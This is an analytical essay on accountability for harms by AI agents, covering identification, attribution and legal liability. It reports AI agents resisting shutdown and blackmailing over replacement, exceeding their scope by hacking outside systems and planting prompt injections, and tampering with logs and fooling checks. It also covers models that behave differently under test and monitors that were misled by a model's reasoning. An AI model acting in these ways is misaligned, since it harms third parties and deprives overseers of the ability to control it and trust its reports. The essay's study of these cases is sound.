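Delegation tokens can also reveal too much. South and colleagues warn that a login provider could follow a person's agents from one service to another. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline doesn't need to know all of that. Flanagan also notes that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's permission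 without learning who gave it. One reasonable compromise would be to give the campsite a pseudonym that differs from site to site, while the login provider keeps the real name and discloses it only under a court order.

### Current adoption

Most agents still arrive without any of this. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that the security company Arkose Labs classified 77.4% of the agent sessions it saw as legitimate, and that 97.7% of those carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. These figures come from a vendor, but if they are roughly right, a campsite that blocked every unidentified agent would also turn away nearly all its honest customers' agents.

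Companies often can't identify their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If five departments share one key, a log that records the key doesn't show whose agent used it.

Payments companies have moved faster, perhaps because they already have to settle disputes over who authorised a purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants.

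Standards bodies are still working on the general problem. In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked companies how they identify and authorise agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. It could therefore help a company keep track of its own agents well before it helps the campsite with a stranger's agent. Flanagan reports that several groups discussed agent identity at a recent meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, and that much of the discussion concerned decades-old problems.

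### What a verified identity proves for each source

| Method | Malicious use | Faulty delegation | Self-originated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity check | Deters people who won't give their real name; fails if the account is stolen or resold | Gives the hosting company someone to warn | The agent passes, because the customer is genuine |
| Agent identifier | Connects one deployer's many agents, unless the deployer omits or forges it | Lets a service report the agent so that someone can stop it | Shows which agent to stop, as long as the agent still presents it |
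| Authenticated delegation | Shows who gave permission, but a criminal can give it too | Shows whether the agent exceeded its permission | The agent passes while it stays within its permission |
| Canary search | Produces a list of possible accounts | Usually finds the account with an exact code | Finds the account if the agent still uses a hosted model |

Knowing who deployed an agent helps most when the deployer was careless, because a phone call may be enough to get the agent stopped. Among malicious deployers, identity checks probably deter opportunists more than professionals, who can use stolen accounts or run their own models. Professionals still have to spend time and money staying anonymous because of these checks, and a mistake can expose them.

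An agent with a goal of its own can pass every identity check without deception, because its deployer is real, its tokens are valid and its password hasn't been stolen. Otsuka and colleagues observe that an authenticated agent can exceed its mandate a moment later, since authentication establishes who is acting, not what they will do next. Records of a model's origin don't solve this because they can't show why it acts as it does. Arbel and colleagues therefore want a second, "thick" kind of identification, which would distinguish AI agents by their stable goals. This is much harder than checking a customer's passport, because copies of one model can pursue different goals and different models can share the same goal.

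Suppose the campsite traces the bookings to a travel agency, which confirms that the account is its own. The agency's owner may have wanted to ruin a competitor. An employee may have told the agent to "keep our options open for August". Or the agent may have been asked only to write brochures, and made the bookings for a purpose that nobody at the agency gave it. The name on the account is the same in all three cases, so the campsite can use it to work out whom to call to get the bookings stopped, but not why the agent made them.

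## Telling a bad instruction from an aim of the agent's own

If the police conclude that nobody at the travel agency wanted to harm the campsite, the agency still has to find out whether the agent made the bookings because of an employee's vague order or because it had an aim of its own.

Several kinds of evidence bear on an agent's reasons, and all of them can mislead.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
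|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether anyone asked for the act or left room for it | People leave out limits that seem obvious to them |
| Permissions | What the agent was able to do, and who allowed it | Access to a booking site is not an order to book |
| Action log | What the agent did, and whether it helped with the task | Different aims can lead to the same actions |
| Written reasoning | What the agent considered before it acted | The agent may leave things out, or argue towards a convenient conclusion |
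| Answers to later questions | Whether the model can recognise the problem | The answer depends on how someone asks |
| Reruns with one thing changed | Which change stops the behaviour | The model may realise that the rerun is a test |

The action log is usually the most reliable of these, provided the agent can't alter it. During the July intrusion at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale.

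### What agents write about their reasons

Anthropic has had to correct an explanation that relied too heavily on its models' written reasoning. The models had broken into other organisations' systems during misconfigured hacking exercises. In July 2026, the company said they appeared to have believed that their targets were part of a simulation, because they had regularly written so. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased, and that it should not have relied on their statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

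In the worst of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To test this against the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but judged it differently once it had a plan that depended on whether the systems were real. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak hints of doubts it did not write down.

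Questioning the model afterwards has similar problems. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. An investigator who stopped after the first question would probably have recorded the attack as an honest misunderstanding.

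### Clarifying the instruction and trying again

A more informative test is to clarify the instruction, run the agent again and see whether the behaviour stops. If an unclear instruction caused the behaviour, a clear one should stop it. Behaviour driven by an aim that doesn't depend on the instruction is more likely to continue.

The best-known use of this test followed experiments in 2025 by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, and o3 sometimes did so even after being told to allow the shutdown.

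In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the experiment, mainly with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect problems until it received the message "Done" and then submit all its answers, so a shutdown partway through meant failing the task. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
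|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions also put the shutdown ahead of everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to save work or submit it early, so the first figure doesn't show that the model sabotaged 93% of the runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The clearest instructions also fixed a second misunderstanding by telling the model to keep asking for problems. In some runs it had done nothing, thinking that this was how to accept the shutdown. o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini made no attempt to avoid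 shutdown in 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

A thousand runs without a failure still leave room for rare ones. If the true failure rate were 0.3% and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The result therefore makes a failure rate much above 0.3% unlikely. But at 0.3%, an agent that faced a million shutdowns would fail about 3,000 times.

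Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, and that the experiment was stronger evidence of accident risk than of a model pursuing its own agenda. The last version in the table best supports this, because a model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after finishing the maths as before. "Ambiguous" doesn't describe the second version well, though, since its instructions already told the model that it must comply.

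Palisade found in a follow-up that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not always remove it. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It reports that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a session, than when it was in the user's message. It is hard to see why a robust survival drive would depend on where the instruction appears. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but notes that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count against widespread resistance.

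In reply to the reanalysis, a Palisade researcher agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, not a general wish to survive. People still disagree about how reassuring this is. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model that can reason will keep discovering this. An explicit order may outweigh that reasoning today, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. A co-author of the post replied that the results fit a narrower explanation, in which the model resists only because this particular shutdown would stop this particular task. The commenter thought a model would only have to think harder to get from the narrow case to the general one.

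The author's distinction is more useful for sorting a harm that has already happened. If the agent's resistance disappears when the task is finished or the user settles the priorities, it came from the task. The commenter's point matters more for prevention, because a firm that clarifies one instruction deals with only one shortcut.

### Blackmail without a conflict of goals

The behavior in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, also from 2025, is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. In the best-known scenario, an agent that handles a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers varied whether the agent had an assigned goal that conflicted with the company's plans and whether it faced replacement. Some models blackmailed the executive when both conditions were present, and some still did when they faced replacement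 without a goal conflict. Explicit safety warnings in the prompt did not reliably prevent the blackmail.

Models from every major provider in the study showed some willingness to do harm of this kind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's statement that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". That rules out a mistake, but an agent can reason deliberately towards a goal that somebody else gave it. The runs without a goal conflict are better evidence of an aim beyond the task, because the agent had no assigned goal to defend against the company. They aren't conclusive, since a model might treat staying in its post as part of the job, or act out the story that a secret and a deadline suggest.

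The safety warnings were also a weaker test than Google DeepMind's clarification, which specified which of two orders took priority. A closer equivalent would have been an instruction to accept replacement even if the agent's work was unfinished. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved like this.

The same problem arises when models protect one another. Researchers at the University of California found models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew others were present. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns, avoiding harm to other agents, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". All three would produce the same behaviour. An experimenter could start to tell these explanations apart by putting something other than a model at risk, such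 as a person's only copy of a manuscript.

### The comparison with talking apes

Words like "solidarity" worry Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025). In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory. They urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

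The warning about anecdotes matters most for finding the source of a harm. A transcript of an agent plotting to avoid replacement shows that a model can produce such a plot, but not whether the agent would have done the same given a clearer instruction, a different task or nothing at stake.

Defenders of the research can reply that one alarming case justifies further study, and that experimenters can then supply the missing comparisons. Google DeepMind's reanalysis made such comparisons, and its result favoured the sceptics. In 2026, other researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues work, ran controlled comparisons on a real incident. Their results give less reason to hope that clear instructions are enough.

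### When clarification only partly works

The incident happened in July 2026, while UK AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. It created fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving the code, and planted instructions meant to trick AI coding assistants. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

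Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, resumed the task from just before the model submitted the code, using a simulator without internet access. They first edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

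An explicit prohibition usually changed the model's conduct, while the facts about the victim changed only its answers. A missing limit is therefore part of the explanation, but not all of it, because three runs continued despite the ban and a reasonable person needs no written rule against attacking strangers. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a ban would normally come in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might have worked better. They suspect "motivated reasoning" in the service of the assigned task, since every invalid argument they found supported carrying on, but they say that this motive is hard to analyse and that their evidence about its origin in training is indirect.

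Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI incident show that the timing of a clarification also matters. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. An investigator who tests only the first arrangement could easily blame the original wording and miss how quickly the agent stopped following the instruction. The test should therefore put the clarified instruction where the original was, with the same amount of work after it.

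The test gave a clearer answer with Opus 4.7, which acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified reruns. Adding a record showing that the company was a real, long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). A banner denying permission reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information and changed nothing. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero. The model's error was about permission, not about whether the company was real, so the incident fits faulty delegation well.

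Another useful test is to offer the agent a way out, since an agent pursuing its own aim would have little reason to quit. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model broke into outside systems after its practice target had shut down. In reruns, Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its own impossible task during the original incident, but the command didn't work. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents.

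### Agents that recognise a test

All these reruns assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried this in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The newer Mythos 5.1 tried it in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

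This looks like rapid progress, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, though Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement comes from better aims and how much from recognising the test. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery either, but in its written reasoning it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave differently where an attack is easier.

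The problem has since grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model with that rate passed a shutdown test 1,000 times out of 1,000, only about 40 of those runs would contain no written suspicion of a test. With the same confidence as before, 40 passes rule out only failure rates above about 7%, whereas 1,000 passes would rule out rates above 0.3%. Even the 7% figure is optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

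A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, and when it does, the change can go in either direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gave little indication of which way those choices went. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the tester rewards obeying every instruction, even a dangerous one.

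A model that thinks its victims are simulated may behave worse than it would in real use. In 89% of the simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote, correctly, that its tools' results were fabricated. Such claims also appear in real environments, as they did in the incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

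In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would shape future models. It appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. If so, the goals came from people, at least as the model understood them, but nobody had asked the model to protect them. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Such reasoning could also defeat the clarified-instruction test, because a model might obey a clear order during training to keep another aim from being trained away.

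### Finding the step where things went wrong

To rerun an incident, investigators first have to find the right moment in a very long record. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of four incidents. A wider search of roughly 481 million found the same four and no others as severe.

Automated monitors can help, but their accuracy depends heavily on their input. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning described the targets as simulated. When Anthropic gave the same monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Investigators should therefore look at what the agent did before they read its explanation.

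UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes three things that monitoring can detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A single log entry may reveal an unauthorised action, but an unsanctioned strategy usually shows only across many entries. A monitor that judges each action separately can therefore miss the strategy.

An investigator who follows *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* would also look for the conditions that made the faulty step more likely. In Anthropic's four incidents, those conditions included the open internet connection, prompts that left out which systems were in scope, a practice target that switched itself off and an exit command that failed. People had created all of these conditions, and fixing them doesn't require explaining the model's motives.

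Telling a bad instruction from an agent's own aim may get harder. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems could become more difficult to audit, monitor and investigate. If agents wrote down less of their reasoning, or wrote it with a reader in mind, investigators would depend more on logs and reruns.

### A procedure that allows for "undetermined"

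An investigator could work through the evidence in this order:

1. Copy the instructions, permissions, logs and model version to a place that the agent can't reach.
2. Search everything the agent read, including web pages and other agents' messages, for an order to do the harm. If a person gave or planted one in order to cause harm, record malicious use.
3. Compare the act with the instructions. If a reasonable reading covers it, or the agent misread them, record faulty delegation.
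4. If the agent broke a stated limit, work out whether the act served the assigned task. If it did, the goal still came from a person. Record faulty delegation, and note separately that the agent knew about the limit.
5. If the act served no assigned task, rerun the agent with a clear prohibition, then with different tasks, and then with permission to stop. Record a self-originated goal only if the behaviour persists through these changes and no person's order explains it.
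6. Record "undetermined" if the reruns conflict, if important records are missing, or if the agent recognises the reruns as tests and nothing else settles the question.

Under the fifth step, only an aim that persists across tasks should count as the agent's own. This standard may be too strict for an agent that hides its aim whenever it suspects a test, so if the behaviour cannot be reproduced, the case is classed as "undetermined" rather than as faulty delegation.

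A finding of "undetermined" is more useful if the investigator also records which sources remain possible and what evidence would decide between them. Suppose the travel agency's agent was meant only to write brochures. The developer reruns the task 50 times and sees no bookings, but in 47 of the runs the agent remarks that the campsite looks like part of a test. The agency kept no copies of the web pages the agent read in July, so an outsider might have planted the order to book. Nobody can now tell whether the agent followed a planted order or pursued an aim of its own. The agency can still remove the agent's access to booking sites, which it never needed to write brochures, and start keeping copies of the pages the agent reads.

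## Whether deterrence and punishment work without a human culprit

Nobody knows why the travel agency's agent made the bookings, so it is unclear whether a threat of punishment would have prevented them. Punishing someone now will protect other campsites only if the prospect of punishment leads someone to decide differently.

### What deterrence needs

A penalty deters an actor who foresees it, minds it, can be found and can choose to act differently. Suppose a competitor offers the furniture retailer's dismissed employee £5,000 to wipe the customer database, and a conviction would cost the employee £40,000 in fines and lost wages. The offer isn't worth taking if:

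chance of punishment × cost of the penalty > gain from the act

If the chance of punishment is 25%, the expected cost is £10,000 and a calculating employee refuses. At 10%, the expected cost falls to £4,000 and the employee may accept. Identity checks can help by raising the chance of punishment.

| Condition | Malicious use | Faulty delegation | Self-originated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the penalty | Usually | Not for a harm that nobody expects, but often for skipping a precaution | Possibly, since models can read the law |
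| Minds it | Usually | Yes | Only if it gets in the way of the agent's aim |
| Can be found | Often not | Usually | The deployer can, but perhaps not every copy of the agent |
| Can choose otherwise | Yes | The deployer can take more care | Uncertain, because training may have made the aim stronger than any threat |

The manager who told an agent to "clean up storage" didn't expect to lose the customer records, and so never considered the penalty for losing them. But the manager did know that giving the agent administrator access was a shortcut. A penalty can therefore deter a careless person if it applies to the carelessness itself.

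Agents sometimes respond to threats, as Garra's pricing agents did when warned of monitoring, but threats may also teach them to hide what they do. The prospect of a second check kept the agents that attacked Hugging Face from submitting the answers they had computed, but it also led them to look for ways to fool the check. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate hearing that these agents spent days trying to hide what they had done, partly by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

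The penalty those agents acted to avoid was failing a test. Fines and prison sentences can't deter an agent that has no money or body. People can shut an agent down or retrain it, but this protects them by disabling the agent, whether or not it objects. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, partly so that future systems would have something a court could take away.

### An attacker whose government protects them

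Deterrence can also fail when there is an obvious human culprit. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The operators told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

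The people behind this campaign intended the harm, presumably knew it was illegal in the countries they attacked, and could have chosen not to do it. But foreign police can't arrest them while their government shelters them. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. If the chance of punishment is close to zero, a longer sentence barely increases the punishment attackers can expect.

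The victims' governments could instead threaten the sponsoring state, for instance with sanctions, but the state may well decide that the secrets are worth the sanctions and continue. Anthropic's own response, which didn't depend on deterrence, was to close the accounts, warn the affected organisations and give the authorities what it had learned.

### Intent in American hacking law

In the July intrusion, by contrast, the company behind the agents was easy to reach once it had come forward. But nobody there is known to have wanted the break-in, and a crime normally requires a guilty state of mind (mens rea) as well as a wrongful act. According to Just Security, the law mostly reserves criminal punishment for people who act deliberately, because the punishment can be so severe.

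The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, describe four of its offences:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information
- accessing a computer with intent to defraud
- knowingly sending code that intentionally causes damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage as a result

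Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think the last offence could plausibly cover a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected, even narrowly, to outside networks. But the offence requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. OpenAI may have been reckless about whether its agents would get out, but that is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face's servers.

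Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 appeal. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He had tried to limit the copying but misjudged the rate, and machines across the country crashed. Morris argued that he never meant to cause damage. The court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

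The precedent would help against someone who sends an agent into strangers' computers and underestimates the damage. It helps much less against OpenAI, because Morris had designed his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI had instructed its agents to use only the assigned flaw. The same problem affects another case that Cohen and colleagues cite, because Porsche deliberately sent the software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car.

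The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is easier to apply when a company intends its agent to access the computer system in question. In March 2026, a federal district court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop on the site, according to Zefang Wu, a lawyer writing for a Harvard law journal. The court did not have to determine whether the agent had gone beyond what Perplexity wanted.

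Intent is a problem under Justice Department policy, which requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under current law.

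Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees, at least about later incidents. He argues that only the first company could plead surprise, and that after several such hacks a company can't say it didn't know. This is a good argument that the company knew of the risk, but it doesn't quite establish intent, because a company can know that its agents might break out and still try to keep them in.

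An executive order signed in June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but not what they have to prove. Mills (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, that nobody had filed criminal charges over the intrusion.

### Paul Ohm's substitution

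At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the July intrusion would produce something resembling an indictment that included a confession. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a person or an AI agent carries out the acts.

The company's legal position would change too if the agents were employees. Under American law, a corporation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. Under English law, the crime must instead be committed by a senior manager acting within their authority. Both rules require a person with a guilty mind, as Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager.

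Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm told the senators criminal law has a place, but that hacking statutes may fail where they require proof of intent, a standard written for people. He thought negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive business practices could already support civil claims. He also recommended strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if no one proves carelessness. Liu reports that Ohm had in mind cases where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so the July intrusion probably wouldn't qualify.

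LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA. The Act already allows civil suits, but only over losses caused by a violation, so a claimant must prove the same intent that a prosecutor would have to prove. A new right to sue would help victims of runaway agents only if Congress also relaxed that requirement.

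### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British law has much the same gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence for a person to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. Section 3 covers a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act, either intending to impair a computer or being reckless about it. "Doing an act" there includes causing an act to be done, which could cover work done through an AI agent.

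But the law firm HSF Kramer doubts that this is enough. It reads recklessness in section 3 as applying to the consequences of an act deliberately aimed at a computer. A person who didn't know an agent would attack that computer has not committed such an act. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm online.

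An offence of that kind could deter people, because it would apply to decisions they have time to think about. A manager who approves a test without safeguards can foresee being prosecuted, wants to avoid it, and can order stronger containment. But the offence might also punish people who meant no harm and misjudged a new technology. Limiting it to recklessness would partly address this objection, since a reckless person knows of the risk and takes it anyway.

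### Judging conduct instead of intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, suggest a more general solution in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They worry that if liability depends on intention, which AI programs lack, people could escape liability by using a program instead of a person. They propose relying on objective standards, which the law already uses widely. A court can ask whether conduct was reasonable, or presume that an actor intended the foreseeable results of an act, without establishing anyone's actual state of mind. The people and companies who design and use AI would have to meet these standards, and nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

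*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly argues that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to the people behind it, because they already infer and impute intent to allocate blame and manage risk. On this view, legal intent was never simply a report of someone's mental state. The argument seems more persuasive for compensation than for prison, because a company that pays for damage it tried to prevent loses money, while imprisoning a person usually requires personal guilt.

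Negligence, the most familiar objective standard, requires reasonable care. Ramakrishnan defends it, with qualifications, as a way to govern the development and release of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. American judges sometimes test whether care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents.

Suppose a garden centre lets an agent control its sprinklers. Each year there is a 10% chance that the agent will leave them running and flood the bookshop next door, ruining £4,000 worth of books. A valve that limits the daily flow costs £300 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. The valve therefore prevents an expected loss of:

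(0.10 − 0.01) × £4,000 = £360

The valve is worth having, but without liability the garden centre might not bother, because it would be paying £300 to save the bookshop £360. If the garden centre has to pay for the damage, it saves £60 a year by fitting the valve. This works even if the agent doesn't fear the courts, because the law gives the garden centre a reason to fit the valve, and the valve limits what the agent can do. It also works whether the agent misread its instructions or was pursuing a goal of its own.

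A garden centre that has fitted the valve will usually owe nothing under negligence for the floods that still happen. Strict liability would make it pay for those too, which gives it a reason to consider whether to use the agent at all. The bookshop would also not have to prove what a careful garden centre would have done, although the garden centre may have to pay for accidents it could not sensibly have avoided.

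Some scholars want to extend to AI agents the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. A court can't find that an agent committed one unless the agent had a legal duty to breach. This is one argument for giving agents legal duties, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, and it holds even if agents never obey them.

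### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Courts have long dealt with harm by animals, which can't form criminal intent. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Harvard Law School lecturer Jordi Weinstock uses the law on such harm to sort AI agents by domesticity, meaning how closely a responsible party controls them, and by dangerousness.

- **Pomeranian:** an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline didn't want to honour. The harm was small and the owner was obvious.
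- **Pitbull:** a military AI system, which is very dangerous but has an owner who can train it.
- **Fox:** an agent with no apparent owner that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code.
- **Wolf:** an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and answers to nobody.

Weinstock also describes "stray dogs", agents that somebody started and then forgot. The retired accountant's agent, which was still chasing settled debts after its owner died, would be one.

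Under traditional common law, someone who keeps a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully they locked the cage. A dog's owner is liable on the same basis only after learning that the dog is dangerous, often because it has bitten somebody before. Kajunju's argument resembles the rule for dogs because it excuses the first company whose agents broke out but not the next. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose proposal Tech Policy Press describes, would apply the wild-animal rule to the development of the most advanced AI, so a developer would be liable even the first time its AI caused harm.

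Neither rule helps with an agent that, like a wild animal, has no keeper. Weinstock suggests encouraging such agents to behave more like those with owners, much as wolves supposedly began to behave like domestic dogs when they came to the edge of villages for food. A bank's website could admit only agents that identify their owner, and a shop could let unknown agents browse but not buy. He also suggests considering some form of incorporation, so that an agent could appear in court. Identification and access limits look more useful for now, because they work even on an agent that isn't deterred by the courts.

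Weinstock and his colleagues are studying England's Charter of the Forest, issued in 1217, for precedents. It required people living near the royal forests to have three claws cut from each large dog's forefoot, so that the dogs could not chase the king's deer, and fined owners who didn't comply. Owners could be fined before their dogs had killed any deer. A modern equivalent would penalise a deployer for giving an agent unrestricted access, even if the agent had done no damage.

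### Defective products and the autonomy defence

Product liability puts pressure on the agent's maker. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products and holds their makers strictly liable for defects, as *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes. Member states must implement the directive by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

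The directive protects only natural persons, and mainly against injury, damage to property and loss of data that they don't use for work. If a defective agent destroyed a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, but the furniture retailer could not claim for its customer records. Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is a company and because OpenAI had not put the research model on the market. The directive should make developers more careful about the products they sell to consumers, but it does little to make them careful about models they are still testing.

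American courts are still unsure whether an AI model is a product, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, offers states a model bill that would settle the question.

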